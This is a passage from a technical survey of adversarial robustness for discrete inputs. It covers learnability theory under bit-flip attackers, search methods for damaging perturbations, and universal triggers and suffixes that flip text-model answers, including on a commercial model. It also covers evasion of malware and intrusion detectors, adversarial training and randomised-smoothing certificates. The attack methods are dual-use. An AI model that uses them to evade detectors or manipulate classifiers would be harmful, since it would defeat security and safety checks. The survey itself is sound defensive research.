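Under error-region risk, the classifier must predict the altered input's true label. Gourdeau and colleagues proved in 2019 that a single bit flip can make learning impossible under this risk, even for rules that read only one bit.

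Suppose the first two bits of every input are equal and the other bits are fair coin flips. Rule A labels each input with its first bit, and rule B labels it with its second.

1. Both rules give every example the same label, so the learner cannot tell which one is true and has to treat both cases alike.
2. Flip the first bit of any input. The first two bits now differ, so A and B give the altered input different labels. The classifier h gives it one label, which is wrong under one of the rules.
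3. On every input, the attacker therefore succeeds if A is true or if B is true. The two risks add up to at least 1, so one of them is at least 1/2.

Neither more examples nor more computing power helps. Without an attacker, the problem is trivial because both rules have a clean error of 0. A similar problem could arise in a table where the billing country and the currency always match, because we could not learn from the data which column matters when an attacker changes only one of them.

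This distribution is extreme because the two bits never differ. But Gourdeau and colleagues also prove a general theorem using distributions that give every string a positive probability. A class is efficiently learnable against one flip for all distributions only if it contains at most two rules and these disagree on every input. In that case, a single example identifies the true rule.

The proof relies on informative examples being very rare. Suppose the first two bits are independent and each is 1 with probability one in a million. In a sample of 10,000, there is a 98% chance that both bits are 0 in every example. A large enough sample would distinguish the rules, but in the proof these 1s become rarer as n grows, so no polynomial number of examples is enough.

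### The log n threshold for conjunctions

Some distributions make robust learning impossible, so we need to restrict the distribution. Gourdeau and colleagues show that, on uniform bits, monotone conjunctions can be learned robustly and efficiently if the budget is O(log n), but not if it grows faster than log n.

A larger budget causes trouble. Suppose the attacker can flip ten bits, and take two conjunctions of 20 variables each, with no variable in common. Random inputs satisfy conjunctions this long so rarely that a sample of 360,000 has about an even chance of containing none that satisfies either. In that case, every label is 0, whichever conjunction is the true rule.

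The attacker can still make the two rules disagree on most inputs. If at least ten of a conjunction's 20 variables are already 1, ten flips are enough to satisfy it, and the other conjunction almost always stays unsatisfied. At least one of the two conjunctions meets this condition on 83% of inputs. By the same argument as before, the classifier's risks under the two rules add up to at least 83%, so one of them is at least 41%.

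The same calculation for other budgets uses conjunctions of 2k variables. The table shows the largest sample that still has an even chance of containing no input that satisfies either conjunction.

| Budget k | Variables in each conjunction | Sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 354 |
| 10 | 20 | 363,000 |
| 15 | 30 | 372 million |
| 20 | 40 | 381 billion |

In *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) prove that for any constant κ below 2 and large enough n, a learner needs at least 2^(κk) examples to be robust to k flips. With κ close to 2, each additional flip multiplies this lower bound by almost four. Without an attacker, the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to n.

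An earlier lower bound by Diochnos and colleagues becomes informative only at about √n bit flips, which is roughly enough to make any classifier with a fixed clean error fail. For a million bits, √n is 1,000, while log₂ n is about 20.

When the budget is O(log n), the old algorithm Find-S is good enough. It never drops a variable of the true conjunction, so the conjunction it returns can only be wrong on inputs whose true label is 1. To cause an error, the attacker must therefore reach an input that satisfies the true conjunction without exceeding the budget.

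- If the true conjunction is short, the sample contains enough inputs labelled 1 for Find-S to recover it exactly. For ten variables out of 100, about 15,600 examples are enough with probability 95%. The error-region risk is then 0.
- If it is long, the attacker can rarely satisfy it. With 40 variables, five flips are enough on fewer than one input in a million.

With a budget of O(log n), a polynomial number of examples is enough for conjunctions of every length. Either the conjunction is short enough for the learner to see an input labelled 1, or it is too long for the attacker to create one. With a larger budget, the attacker can create such an input for some conjunctions that are too long for the learner to see one.

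The positive result also holds for log-Lipschitz distributions, in which flipping one bit changes a string's probability by at most a fixed factor α. These distributions allow some dependence between features, but no two bits can always be equal. The uniform distribution has α = 1.

### Decision lists

A decision list is a series of if-then rules, and the first one that applies gives the label. Each condition is a conjunction of at most w variables or negated variables. For example, a list might output 1 if x1 AND x2 holds, otherwise 0 if x3 is 0, and otherwise 1.

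For a constant budget on uniform bits, robust learning follows from ordinary learning. Any fixed flip leaves the error-region risk equal to the clean error. There are N possible flips, so the risk when the flip can depend on the input is at most N times the clean error. A learner can therefore keep this risk to at most ε by aiming for a clean error of ε/N. If the budget grows with log n, N grows faster than any polynomial, and this argument no longer gives an efficient learner.

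For decision lists with a fixed w, Gourdeau and colleagues (2022) prove that an ordinary learner is robust to log n flips if its clean error is low enough. The proof divides the inputs where h and c disagree into regions, according to which rule applies in each list. To move an input into a region, the attacker must satisfy a set of clauses. If many of these clauses have no variables in common, the attacker usually needs too many flips. Otherwise, fixing the values of a few variables leaves shorter clauses, and the argument repeats.

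The bound is polynomial but far too large to use. On uniform bits, the exponent of 1/ε is of order 32 for w = 1 and 16,000 for w = 2. Gourdeau and colleagues suggest that a learner designed for robustness might do better than one that treats ordinary learning as a black box.

They leave open whether every efficient PAC learner is also robust to log n flips on uniform bits, though every class studied so far suggests that it is. Gourdeau's thesis also covers parities, majority functions and decision trees, but the question was still open for linear classifiers on bits. Linear classifiers include all conjunctions, so they cannot be learned efficiently beyond the log n threshold either.

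### Asking about inputs near the examples

So far, the learner could not choose which inputs to see. If it can ask for the true label of any string, monotone conjunctions become easy to learn. The string of all 1s has the label 1, and setting one bit at a time to 0 shows which variables are in the conjunction. The learner can therefore identify the rule exactly with n queries.

If variables may be negated, the learner does not start with a string that satisfies the conjunction and has to find one by guessing. In their work on local queries, Gourdeau and colleagues prove that, for a budget of k flips on uniform bits, 2^k random examples and 2^(k−1) label queries are not enough, even if the learner can query strings at any distance from the examples. For 20 flips, that is about a million examples and half a million queries.

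Local equivalence queries, which return an input in the ball around an example that the learner's current classifier gets wrong, if there is one, are much more powerful. They work only if the ball's radius is at least the attacker's budget. Suppose the attacker can flip three bits, the queries reach only two, and every example is the string of all 0s. The true rule is either x1 AND x2 AND x3 or x1 AND x2 AND x3 AND x4. Both rules output 0 on every string within two flips, so no query can distinguish them. With three flips, the attacker can reach 1110…0, where the first rule outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

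If the radius equals the budget, conjunctions are efficiently learnable for every distribution. The learner starts with the conjunction of all n variables and their negations, which no string satisfies. Each mistake it receives is a string with the true label 1, so the learner removes every condition that the string violates. Each mistake removes at least one condition, so the learner receives at most 2n mistakes. For 100 bits and ε = δ = 0.05, it needs 2,258 random examples and at most 2,458 queries, whatever the budget.

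These queries also solve the problem of the two equal bits, because a query with radius 1 reveals a string on which the wrong rule fails. Gourdeau and colleagues suggest approximating these queries in practice by simulating an attacker who looks for mistakes, which they view as a form of adversarial training.

### Enough examples but too much computation

A learner may have enough examples and still be unable to find a robust classifier in a reasonable time. Gourdeau and colleagues (2019) start with any class that is computationally hard to learn, write each bit of the input 2k + 1 times, and add the correct label as a final bit.

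A classifier can read the label from the final bit unless an attacker can flip that bit, in which case it has to work out the label from the rest of the string. A robust classifier exists because k flips cannot change the majority in any group of 2k + 1 copies. The number of examples needed to identify a robust classifier does not depend on k.

But an efficient robust learner could solve the original hard problem. We could encode that problem's training examples in this way, run the learner on them, and classify new inputs by putting a random bit in the final position. The argument works for both error-region and corrupted-instance risk.

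### When the original label is the right answer

Under corrupted-instance risk, the learner needs no queries because the correct answer is the original input's label, which the sample includes. The lowest possible risk may be well above 0, so the learner's goal also changes to achieving a risk within ε of that of the best classifier in its class.

In the example with two equal bits, every classifier has a corrupted-instance risk of at least 1/2 against an adversary who can flip one bit, and always answering 0 achieves this. A learner that is allowed to output a constant classifier can therefore match the best possible risk without seeing any data. Needing few examples does not show that the resulting classifier performs well.

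For a large or infinite class, the number of examples depends on its VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. This is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, take the eight rules that each read one of eight bits, and these three inputs:

- 00001111
- 00110011
- 01010101

The columns contain all eight combinations of three labels, so the rules can label these inputs in every possible way. Four inputs would need 16 combinations, so the VC dimension is 3. In ordinary learning, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

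Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, define an adversarial VC dimension the same way as the ordinary one, except that it counts patterns of the attacker's success or failure on the inputs instead of patterns of labels. It can be larger or smaller than the ordinary VC dimension. For linear classifiers on real vectors, the two are equal under the usual distance limits. The proof requires the set of allowed changes to be convex, so it does not cover a limit on the number of changed features.

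If the attacker has only N possible perturbations, a counting argument from *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022) bounds the adversarial VC dimension.

1. The attacker can turn m inputs into at most Nm strings.
2. A class with VC dimension d can label Nm strings in at most about (Nm)^d ways.
3. These labels determine where the attacker succeeds. To produce all 2^m patterns of success and failure, the class therefore needs 2^m to be at most about (Nm)^d.
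4. This limits m to order d·log(dN).

The bound therefore depends only on the logarithm of N, the number of perturbations. The natural logarithm of N is 12 for three flips among 100 bits, and about 222 for 20 changes among the Android features. *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning* (Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour, 2018) gave an earlier bound that grew with N·log N, which is about two million for the 100 bits.

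This bound on the number of examples grows roughly in proportion to the budget, because log N does. Under error-region risk, the number needed to learn conjunctions from random examples grows exponentially with the budget. The difference arises because an example's label gives the corrupted-instance learner the required answer for every string in the ball around that example.

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) extends the logarithmic bound to attackers who choose among a limited number of probability distributions for each input. The extended bound covers defences that add random noise after the attacker changes the input.

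### Classifiers outside the original class

These bounds let the learner use robust empirical risk minimisation, which chooses from the class the classifier that the attacker defeats on the fewest training examples. A learner that always returns a member of the class, as this one does, is called proper. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that proper learning can fail when there are infinitely many perturbations, even if the VC dimension is 1.

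We can build a small version of their example from ten inputs whose balls do not overlap. The class contains one classifier for each of the 1,024 subsets of these inputs. Each classifier answers 0 on one string in the ball around each input in its subset, and 1 on all other strings. No two classifiers answer 0 on the same string, so we can identify the classifier, and therefore all its other answers, from a single 0. The VC dimension is therefore only 1. But for every subset of the ten inputs, there is a classifier for which the attacker can succeed on exactly those inputs, so the adversarial VC dimension is at least 10.

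The full proof uses 3m inputs and classifiers that are each vulnerable on m of them. The data come from only 2m of the inputs, chosen so that some classifier in the class is safe on all of them. A sample of m examples does not reveal which of the remaining inputs can occur, so a proper learner often picks a classifier that is vulnerable on some that can. An improper learner could use the classifier that always answers 1, which is never wrong here but is not in the class.

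The example with ten inputs needs 512 exceptional strings in each ball, and each additional input doubles that number, which is why the logarithm of N limits the problem. For strings of fixed length, N is finite, so a proper learner always succeeds with enough examples.

Montasser and colleagues also proved that, if the learner may be improper, a finite VC dimension is enough for robust learning with any perturbation sets. Their bound on the number of examples was exponential in the VC dimension. The 2026 paper on optimal VC rates mentioned earlier reduced the bound to a constant factor times the number needed in ordinary learning. In *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), Montasser concludes that robust learning has to go beyond empirical risk minimisation.

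*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) considers, for each classifier, the set of inputs on which the attacker can change that classifier's prediction. If the class of these sets also has a finite VC dimension, proper learning is still possible.

*Adversarially Robust Learning* (2022) points out that a finite VC dimension is sufficient but not necessary for robust learning. If the attacker can turn any input into any other, only a classifier that always gives the same answer can be robust, and choosing the better of the two possible answers is easy however large the class of classifiers is.

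### Learning with tolerance

Relaxing the goal slightly also makes robust learning easier. A tolerant learner has to withstand k changes, but its risk only has to come close to the lowest risk that any classifier in the class achieves against a somewhat larger budget. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, from 2025, gives a simple method for this, which works as follows for a budget of 3 and a comparison budget of 4.

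1. Choose the classifier in the class that performs best on the training examples against four changes.
2. To classify a new string, take a majority vote of this classifier's answers on all strings within one change of it.

If the vote is wrong on some string within three changes of x, the original classifier is wrong on at least half of the strings within one change of that string. These strings all lie within four changes of x, so the original classifier's errors make up a noticeable share of the ball of radius four around x. A limited number of test strings in each such ball is then enough to detect these errors. The counting argument with finite N therefore applies, and the learner never needs to find the test strings.

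The number of examples needed grows nearly in proportion to the VC dimension, with no further assumptions about the class. Only the vote can produce a final classifier outside the class. Going outside the class is sometimes necessary, because the paper also gives a class of VC dimension 1 on real vectors that no proper learner can learn, even with tolerance.

Tolerance helps most with real-valued inputs, where the number of perturbations is infinite. For 100 bits, the ball of radius 4 contains about 40,000 times as many strings as the ball of radius 1. The logarithm of this ratio is 10.6, and the logarithm of N at three flips is 12.0, so tolerance would hardly change the number of examples.

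The same paper shows how tolerance can reduce the number of labels needed. When some classifier in the class withstands the larger budget, the learner considers every labelling that such a classifier could give a large unlabelled sample, and keeps one classifier for each labelling. It then uses a smaller labelled sample to choose among these classifiers. Trying all the labellings would be very slow.

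### Samples for universal perturbations

All the learning theorems above concern attackers who see each input before changing it. None of the works cited here gives a theory of learning against universal perturbations on discrete data. For a fixed classifier, however, a standard inequality shows how many samples are enough to estimate how well every universal perturbation works.

Take one perturbation and test it on m random inputs that played no part in training. By Hoeffding's inequality, its measured success rate differs from its true rate by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2mε²). With N perturbations, the probability that any of the estimates is off by more than ε is at most N times as large. Setting 2N·e^(−2mε²) = δ and solving for m gives

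m = (1/(2ε²)) · ln(2N/δ)

For 100 bits, three flips and ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives 3,143 samples. That is enough to test all 166,751 perturbations, and is only about four times the 738 needed to test a single one to the same accuracy. For 20 changes among the Android features, the formula gives about 45,000 samples. The dataset contains more applications than that, but no computer could test 10⁹⁶ perturbations on them.

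The logarithm of N protects against perturbations that succeed on the sample by luck. If each perturbation worked on half of all inputs, independently of the others, about 163 of the 166,751 perturbations would succeed on all ten inputs in a sample of ten.

We can estimate the input-specific risk from just the 738 samples, whatever N is, because for each input we only record whether any perturbation succeeds. But we have to search the whole ball around each sample, which is difficult.

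To learn a classifier, we need estimates that hold for every member of the class at once. If the class contains M classifiers, we replace N with NM. For all conjunctions on 100 bits, with negations allowed, this raises the number of samples needed from 3,143 to 25,115. Under corrupted-instance risk, the learner can then choose the conjunction whose worst universal perturbation has the lowest measured success rate. Its true universal risk will be within 2ε of the lowest in the class.

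Under error-region risk, a universal attacker can be as damaging as an input-specific one. In the example with two equal bits, always flipping the first bit makes the two rules disagree on every input, so learning is impossible for that distribution even if the attacker must choose the flip before seeing the input.

Flipping fixed bits of uniform inputs cannot raise the error-region risk above the clean error, so every ordinary learner is robust to such flips. Overwriting k fixed bits restricts the inputs to 1/2^k of all strings, which can raise the error by a factor of at most 2^k. To keep the error within ε, a learner can aim for a clean error of ε/2^k, which takes polynomially many examples when k is O(log n). The same bound holds for a fixed-position attacker, because there are only 2^k ways to set the controlled bits.

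For conjunctions, overwriting leads to the same log n threshold as input-specific flips. If two conjunctions of k variables have no variables in common and the attacker overwrites all the variables of one with 1s, the two conjunctions disagree on almost every input. For k = 10, a sample of about 350 inputs has an even chance of containing none that satisfies either conjunction, and this sample size doubles with each additional overwritten bit.

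## Searching for a damaging perturbation

An attacker who sees each input chooses at most k positions and a new symbol for each to maximise the classifier's loss. The loss rises as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label, which most attacks take to be the original input's label. Attackers use the loss because the predicted label often stays the same until the attack succeeds, so it doesn't reveal which earlier changes helped. When the ball is small, an attacker can solve the problem by checking every input in it. Otherwise, practical attacks examine only a tiny part of the ball.

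### Why no fast method works for every classifier

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019) prove in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* that the attacker's problem is NP-hard. They show that a fast method for it would also solve subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target.

Suppose a form has the entries 3, 7, 12 and 20, and the attacker can blank out entries, which then count as 0. The loss is highest when the entries add up to 23, and falls with the square of the difference between their sum and 23. The only way to reach the maximum is to blank out 7 and 12, so finding the best attack means finding which entries to keep so that they add up to 23. We can turn any subset-sum problem into an attack like this, and no known method solves subset sum quickly for long lists of large numbers.

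This result applies to the worst case and to budgets that grow with the input. For a fixed k, enumeration takes polynomial time, though it may still be too slow in practice. Some classifiers are easy to attack optimally. In a linear classifier, the effect of each change on the score doesn't depend on the other changes, so the attacker can find the best symbol for each position and make the k changes with the largest gains.

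### When greedy search comes close

Greedy search makes one change at a time, trying every option at each step and keeping the most damaging one. For three flips among 100 bits, this takes 100 + 99 + 98 = 297 runs of the classifier, compared with 166,751 for checking the whole ball.

Lei and colleagues give conditions under which greedy search is guaranteed to do reasonably well. For a set S of positions, let f(S) be the most the attacker can raise the target label's score by changing only positions in S.

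- f is monotone if adding a position to S never lowers f(S). This always holds here, because the attacker can leave the extra position unchanged.
- f is submodular if gains diminish. Whenever T contains S, and i is a position outside T, f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) is at least f(T ∪ {i}) − f(T).

If both conditions hold, greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible rise. The proof is short.

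1. Let M be the largest rise possible with k positions, and suppose greedy search has reached f(S). Adding all k of the best positions to S would bring the rise to at least M.
2. Because gains diminish, these positions add no more together than the sum of what each would add to S alone. At least one of them therefore adds (M − f(S))/k or more.
3. Greedy search picks a position at least as good, so each step removes at least 1/k of the remaining shortfall.
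4. After k steps, the shortfall is at most (1 − 1/k)^k × M, which is less than M/e.

With three changes, greedy search is guaranteed to achieve at least 70% of the largest possible rise in the score, but that may not be enough to change the prediction. If the best attack raises the score by 1 and the prediction changes only at a rise of 0.8, greedy search may stop at 0.75 and miss the attack.

Few real classifiers meet the second condition. Lei and colleagues describe two simplified neural networks that they say meet it. In the first, filters scan the text, only each filter's strongest response counts, and every response favours the target label. Once a new word has triggered a filter, another word that triggers it adds little. This argument works if each filter reads one word at a time, each word has one permitted replacement, and no replacement weakens a response. The theorem as stated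 also covers filters that read several words and words with several replacements, but it can fail in those cases.

The second network reads the text word by word and carries forward only one number. Its activation function must also be concave, meaning that its slope never increases. This excludes the common ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged.

### When two changes work only together

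Suppose a filter reads two neighbouring words, and its response is 1 if both have changed and 0 otherwise. Changing either word alone leaves the response at 0, so greedy search does not favour either as a first change. A ReLU filter can behave exactly this way, which is why the theorem fails for filters that read several words.

Greedy search can also start with the wrong change. On the form with the target of 23, it first blanks out 20 because the remaining entries add up to 22, and no second change then helps. The correct first changes, blanking out 12 or 7, look worse because they leave totals of 30 and 35.

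*Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (Ivgi and Berant, 2021) illustrates the same problem with a film review. The best initial substitution lowers the probability of the correct label to 0.60, and the second best lowers it to 0.65. Only the second leads to a text on which the probability falls below 0.5. The paper's best-first search keeps the rejected texts in a queue and returns to them if the current path stops improving.

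To reduce the number of texts to try at each step, the search first hides each word in turn to see which one matters most, and then tries synonyms only for that word. In a collection of long film reviews, the average review has 97 replaceable words with about 3.6 synonyms each, so a step takes about 101 runs of the classifier instead of 350.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, had used a similar two-stage search. It masks each position once to find the k positions with the greatest effect, then chooses a replacement for each in turn. Changing five characters reduced the accuracy of a four-topic news classifier from 90% to chance.

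### Using the gradient

An attacker who knows a neural network's parameters can avoid many of these runs by using the gradient of the loss. The network first turns each word into a vector of numbers, and the gradient measures how quickly the loss would change if any one of these numbers changed slightly.

1. Run the network once and calculate the gradient for every word's vector.
2. For each permitted replacement, multiply the difference between the new and old vectors by the gradient, coordinate by coordinate, and add up the results. This estimates the change in the loss without running the network again.
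3. Make the most promising replacement, recalculate the gradient and repeat.

The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and replacing one word with another may be a large change. Lei and colleagues therefore use the gradient only to choose which words to replace. Their method selects the five words with the largest gradients, runs the network on combinations of permitted replacements for them, and keeps the most damaging combination.

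The table gives the share of texts on which each of three attacks succeeded against a convolutional network. Each attack could replace up to 20% of the words in a text.

| Task | Gradient estimates only | Greedy search | Gradient chooses positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 12.8% | 28.4% | 45.4% |
| Spam | 3.4% | 24.9% | 45.3% |
| Business reviews | 9.1% | 45.0% | 55.9% |

When allowed to replace 5% of the words, the last method succeeded on 39.7%, 12.9% and 20.7% of texts. At the larger budget it was also about four times as fast as greedy search. Part of its advantage may come from an unusual test setup in which the network randomly switched off 5% of its units even when classifying. Lei and colleagues suggest that this noise hid the effect of single replacements.

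*Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs* (Bao, Han and colleagues, 2022) treats choosing which features to change as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which the attacker learns by trial how useful each feature is. The attack uses the gradient to shortlist features. It then favours those that have most raised the score of a wrong label so far, with a bonus for features it has rarely tried.

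On a Windows malware detector with 5,000 yes/no features and a budget of 14 changes, this search succeeded on 91% of inputs, greedy search on 88% and a gradient attack on 67%. This search took about three seconds per input, while greedy search took seven minutes. The attacks altered the list of features that the detector reads, so a working program with those features may not exist.

### Searching over probabilities

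We can also make the problem continuous by letting the attacker choose probabilities instead of symbols, as *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training* does (Xu, He and colleagues, 2023).

1. Give each position its own probability distribution over the alphabet.
2. Calculate the average loss on strings drawn from these distributions, and subtract a penalty if they are likely to differ from the original in too many positions.
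3. Adjust the probabilities step by step in the direction that raises the result. Drawing a symbol is an abrupt choice with no gradient, so the method uses a weighted blend of symbols that behaves almost like a random draw.
4. Draw 100 strings from the final distributions and keep any that are within the budget and change the prediction.

They tested the method on gene fragments with 60 positions and five possible symbols at each. With five changes, it found a damaging change for 92.9% of fragments, compared with 83.7% for greedy search. A search they call brute force reached 92.6%, but it tried only the 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations of symbols at five positions selected in advance, while about 5.7 billion strings are within five changes of each fragment. We therefore do not know how many of the remaining fragments have a damaging change.

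The difference in running time was greater for intrusion reports, which each contain 20 log entries with 1,103 possible values. With two changes, the partial brute-force search succeeded on 81.2% of reports in 2,028 seconds, and the probabilistic method on 80.5% in 14 seconds. With three changes, brute force took more than ten hours. With five, the probabilistic method succeeded on 96.6% of reports and greedy search on 91.2%.

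Bao and colleagues used the same collection of reports and the same budget of five, but their greedy search succeeded on only 80%. Both teams attacked LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, but trained them separately, so the 92% that Bao and colleagues' own method achieved should not be compared with the 96.6% above.

Some attackers can do most of the computation in advance. Yang and colleagues also trained a second network to propose which positions to change and which symbols to put there. This attack succeeded less often than their greedy attack but needed far fewer runs for each new text.

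### Training on the perturbations found

Adversarial training adds altered inputs to the training data with their original labels. Lei and colleagues attacked 20% of the training texts, added the altered texts to the training data and retrained each model once. For their LSTM, accuracy under attack rose from 16.5% to 32.7% on news, from 31.1% to 50.1% on spam and from 30.0% to 46.7% on reviews. For their convolutional network, it rose by about five percentage points on news and spam and by 21 on reviews. Accuracy on unaltered texts hardly changed.

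Retraining once uses altered texts chosen to fool the old model, but the new model has different weaknesses. Ivgi and Berant therefore generated new attacks at every training step, and compared this with methods that need less computation on long film reviews. The attacker could replace up to 10% of the words with synonyms.

| Training data | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Training time |
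|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 93.4% | 41.2% | 1× |
| Plus attacks found once | 93.7% | 54.3% | 60× |
| Plus eight random variants of each review | 93.8% | 60.9% | 8× |
| Plus new attacks at every step | 94.2% | 78.9% | 271× |

Training on random variants, which require no search, worked better than training on attacks found once. Generating new attacks worked best but took a great deal of computation. It also raised accuracy under attack from 50.0% to 68.7% on yes/no questions about a passage, and from 80.5% to 85.3% on single sentences from film reviews. On the long reviews, accuracy also rose from 54.1% to 81.9% against a genetic algorithm that was not used in training.

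Xu and colleagues trained similarly with their probabilistic attack and did find a trade-off. As they allowed larger changes during training, the genetic attack's success rate against an LSTM fell from 37.5% to 26.3%, but the error on clean inputs rose from 16.1% to 18.4%.

### Searching for one change that works on many inputs

A universal attacker needs a different objective. Given m sample inputs x₁, …, xₘ with labels y₁, …, yₘ, the attacker looks for the fixed change δ within the budget that maximises

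(1/m) × the sum, over all j, of loss(h(δ(xⱼ)), yⱼ)

Testing one candidate now takes m runs of the classifier. The search is still NP-hard, since with a single sample input it can be the same problem as before. Greedy search also has a new difficulty, because a fixed change can raise the loss on some inputs and lower it on others.

The attacker also needs the change to work on inputs outside the sample. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) requires a universal change to work with high probability over the data distribution, even when the features constrain one another.

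An early example for text is the trigger search of Wallace and colleagues (2019), which averages the gradient over a batch of texts, uses it to find promising replacements for each word of the trigger, and repeats until the trigger stops improving. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) repeated the method in a small study, *Universal Adversarial Triggers*. Putting three words in front of positive sentences from film reviews lowered accuracy from 91% to 9%.

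The gradient contributed surprisingly little to the attack. Choosing the best of a set of randomly sampled triggers reduced accuracy to 11%, and using "bad bad bad" as the trigger reduced it to 38%. The strongest trigger, "sucks lifeless lifeless", is itself negative, so a person might also call the altered review negative, and some of the attack's successes may not be classifier mistakes. Retraining on triggers raised accuracy under attack from 12% to 48%.

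For malware, limits on what an attacker can change may make the search much smaller. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) computes one perturbation for all malicious files. In one of its datasets, an attacker can change only 17 of the 2,381 features without breaking the file or stopping it from working.

### Universal attacks that beat tailored ones

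Two recent studies measured both kinds of attack against the same classifier with the same budget. In both, the universal attack succeeded more often.

*FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) attacks Jev, a commercial model that answers a fixed question about a text by giving a probability to each permitted answer. The attacker could add up to 32 tokens (words or parts of words) to the end of a document, but could not name the subject of the question. Across nine public datasets, searching for a separate suffix for each document succeeded on 58 of 180 documents (32%). A single suffix per dataset, found using ten documents, changed the answer on 43% of 264 new documents. On one dataset, the separate searches succeeded on 5% of documents and the shared suffix on 63%.

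*A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2025) reports a similar comparison for a network intrusion detector. The attacker could directly change five of 76 features, such as the number of packets sent, and had to recalculate eight others that depend on them. Each change was limited to 4% of the feature's range, so this budget is not a Hamming distance. Two standard tailored attacks made the detector miss about 40% of intrusions, while the best universal perturbation made it miss about 90%.

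| Classifier | Budget | Universal | Tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, on documents | 32 added tokens | 43% | 32% |
| Intrusion detector | 4% of each feature's range | about 90% | about 40% |

The universal risk can never exceed the input-specific risk, so these results mean the tailored searches were poor. On the intrusion detector, a perfect tailored search would have succeeded on at least about 90% of intrusions, so the standard attacks missed more than half of the possible successes. The comparison for Jev is less direct because the two searches used different documents and different amounts of effort.

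The universal searches were not optimal either. Liu and colleagues found a suffix using scientific papers and tried it on five other datasets with different questions. It changed the answer on 90% to 100% of the documents. Suffixes found using those datasets' own documents changed the answer on at most 67%.

### What a failed search shows

If a search finds no damaging perturbation, the input may be robust, or the search may have missed one. The share of inputs that a classifier still labels correctly after an attack is therefore only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, which is the share it would label correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Ivgi and Berant state this limitation.

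Their ordinary model for long film reviews shows how loose the bound can be. All the attacks could use the same substitutions, but the model's accuracy was 73.1% against random substitutions, 70.2% against TextFooler (an established attack), 54.1% against the genetic algorithm and 49.9% against best-first search. When a review counted as robust only if both TextFooler and best-first search failed, accuracy was 41.2%. The gap between HotFlip and full enumeration in the earlier experiment was even larger.

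Testing with a weak attack can also make the less robust of two models look more robust. Ivgi and Berant trained one model on TextFooler attacks generated once and another on random substitutions redrawn at every training step. The first model did slightly better against TextFooler (77.5% versus 76.4%) but much worse against best-first search (52.5% versus 68.5%).

The upper bound is probably much tighter for the single sentences than for the long reviews. The sentences had an average of about 28 permitted variants each, and the attacks could run the model up to 2,000 times per sentence, enough to try every variant of most sentences. The long reviews had an average of about 2 × 10⁶⁴ permitted variants each.

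Even the upper bound depends on the altered inputs keeping their original labels. Ivgi and Berant found that an earlier set of permitted substitutions included replacing "compelling" with "unconvincing", which reverses the meaning of a review. With their stricter rules, people labelled 96% of the attacked long reviews correctly, compared with 98% of the originals.

Using several attacks brings the measured accuracy closer to the true value. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025), for example, tests defended detectors with a new attack for yes/no features and four older ones. The results in the previous section suggest also trying the best universal perturbations on every input that survives a tailored search, since this adds little computation. Even if every attack fails, we still need a certificate to establish that an input is robust.

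## Proving that no allowed change alters the prediction

Checking every input in the ball is practical only for small budgets. For larger ones, we need a proof that covers the whole ball without checking each input. The most general method adds random noise to the input. It works with any classifier because it uses only the classifier's predictions.

### Voting on noisy copies

Randomised smoothing turns an existing classifier, called the base classifier, into a new one.

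1. Make many copies of the input. In each copy, keep every symbol with a fixed probability and otherwise replace it with a different symbol chosen at random.
2. Run the base classifier on each copy.
3. Output the most common answer.

Two inputs that differ in one symbol produce similar collections of noisy copies, so the votes on them cannot differ much. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) calculates the largest possible difference for discrete inputs. The resulting certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the base classifier.

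Suppose the noise flips each bit with probability 0.2, and a noisy copy of x gets the label A with probability 0.9. An attacker changes the first bit of x from 0 to 1.

1. Before the attack, a noisy copy starts with 0 with probability 0.8 and with 1 with probability 0.2. The attack swaps these probabilities and does not affect the noise in the other bits.
2. Every copy that starts with 0 therefore becomes four times less likely, and every copy that starts with 1 becomes four times more likely.
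3. In the worst case, A's votes come mostly from copies that start with 0. Those copies can supply at most 0.8 of the 0.9, so at least 0.1 comes from copies that start with 1.
4. The attack shrinks the 0.8 to 0.2 and raises the 0.1 to 0.4. A's share is then 0.2 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.6.

A keeps its majority, so the attack fails. The same calculation holds for every other bit, so no single flip can change the prediction. If A's share p had been 0.85, its worst-case share after a flip would be 0.2 + 4 × 0.05 = 0.4, and we could not certify the prediction. Solving 0.2 + 4(p − 0.8) = 0.5 gives p = 0.875, the share A must exceed for certification.

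Missing the threshold does not mean that an attack exists. A base classifier's share can fall from 0.85 to 0.4 if it answers A whenever the first bit is 0 and on a quarter of the other copies. Few real classifiers depend so heavily on one bit, but we cannot rule this out from the vote alone.

### From one flip to several

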